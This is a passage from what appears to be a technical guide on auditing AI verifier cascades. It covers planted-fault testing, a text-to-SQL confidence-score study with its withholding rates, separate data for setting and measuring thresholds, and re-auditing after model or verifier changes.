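Random audits find few examples of rare errors, so an operator may also want to plant some by introducing a known fault into a correct output and testing whether the cascade still accepts it. The unchanged output should go through the same checks, because a verifier that rejects both versions has not detected the fault. In *EngTrace*, for example, a judge gets credit for a planted fault only if it flags the altered step but not the original.

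Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a system that answers questions from databases and withholds answers with low confidence scores. They planted eight kinds of error, with 60 examples of each. The system withheld every answer with a nonexistent table, a bad join between tables, a placeholder code treated as real data, or a wrong number in the text. For each of the other four kinds, such as a wrong time period or an incomplete answer, it withheld 70% to 90%.

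These figures overstate the system's performance, because it had already withheld between 33% and 42% of the answers before the researchers planted errors in them. When the researchers planted a wrong aggregate, such as a total in place of an average, in 37 answers that the system had not withheld, it then withheld 26 of them. It did much worse on the model's own mistakes, withholding only 43.7% of the wrong answers.

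Planted errors are useful for testing whether a particular check works and whether it still works after an update. They cannot replace a random audit, because the errors people think to plant are probably easier to detect than the ones a model makes. A cascade could catch every planted error and still have a false acceptance rate of 60%.

### Separate data for thresholds

An operator can also use audit labels to set thresholds but, as the test of Jev on 495 claims showed, should not then use the same labels to measure the result. Venkat and Anjali used separate benchmarks for the two steps. After examining the system on BIRD, they designed a new rule based mainly on agreement among five sampled answers. They fixed the rule and its thresholds before generating any answers for Spider.

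The main improvement held up on the new questions. The rule withheld 8.8% of correct answers, compared with 49.0% for the original score, and its AUROC was 0.725, up from 0.566. Part of the drop in withheld correct answers came from withholding less overall, since the share of wrong answers withheld also fell, from 54.8% to 35.6%.

Another finding from BIRD, that an empty query result signals a wrong answer, did not hold on Spider. Answers based on an empty result were right only 6.5% of the time on BIRD but 73.0% of the time on Spider. An operator who had relied on BIRD alone would have withheld many correct answers. Even the second test had only 73 wrong answers, fewer than the minimum of 100 that Venkat and Anjali had set, and a model supplied the labels.

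An operator can randomly split each batch of audit labels in two, using one half to adjust the cascade and the other to measure its errors. If the operator adjusts the cascade again based on that measurement, they need new labels for the next one.

### When something changes

An audit result applies only to a particular combination of answering model, verifiers and tasks. Ameur and colleagues tested a method in which an operator measures a judge's error rates once and uses them to correct the scores of other AI agents. In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, the corrected success rate of the worst-affected agent was wrong by 24.5 percentage points on average, and the method never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 trials. With a random audit of each agent, every agent's average error was below 0.3 points.

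Collecting more labels from the old agents was a poor substitute for auditing the new agent's own runs. In another test, correcting for the type of task and the length and tool use of each run left a typical error of 7.7 points, even with 4,800 old labels. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's runs gave an error of about 2 points.

The response depends on which part has changed. If the operator replaces a verifier, the new one can judge stored outputs that already have gold labels, which gives a quick first estimate without more human work. If the answering model changes, the stored outputs no longer represent what the cascade receives, so the operator needs labels for new outputs. Upgrades to the answering model need particular care because the upgraded model's remaining mistakes may be much harder for the same verifier to detect. Until there are enough new labels, the operator can raise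 the acceptance threshold or audit a larger share of the released outputs.
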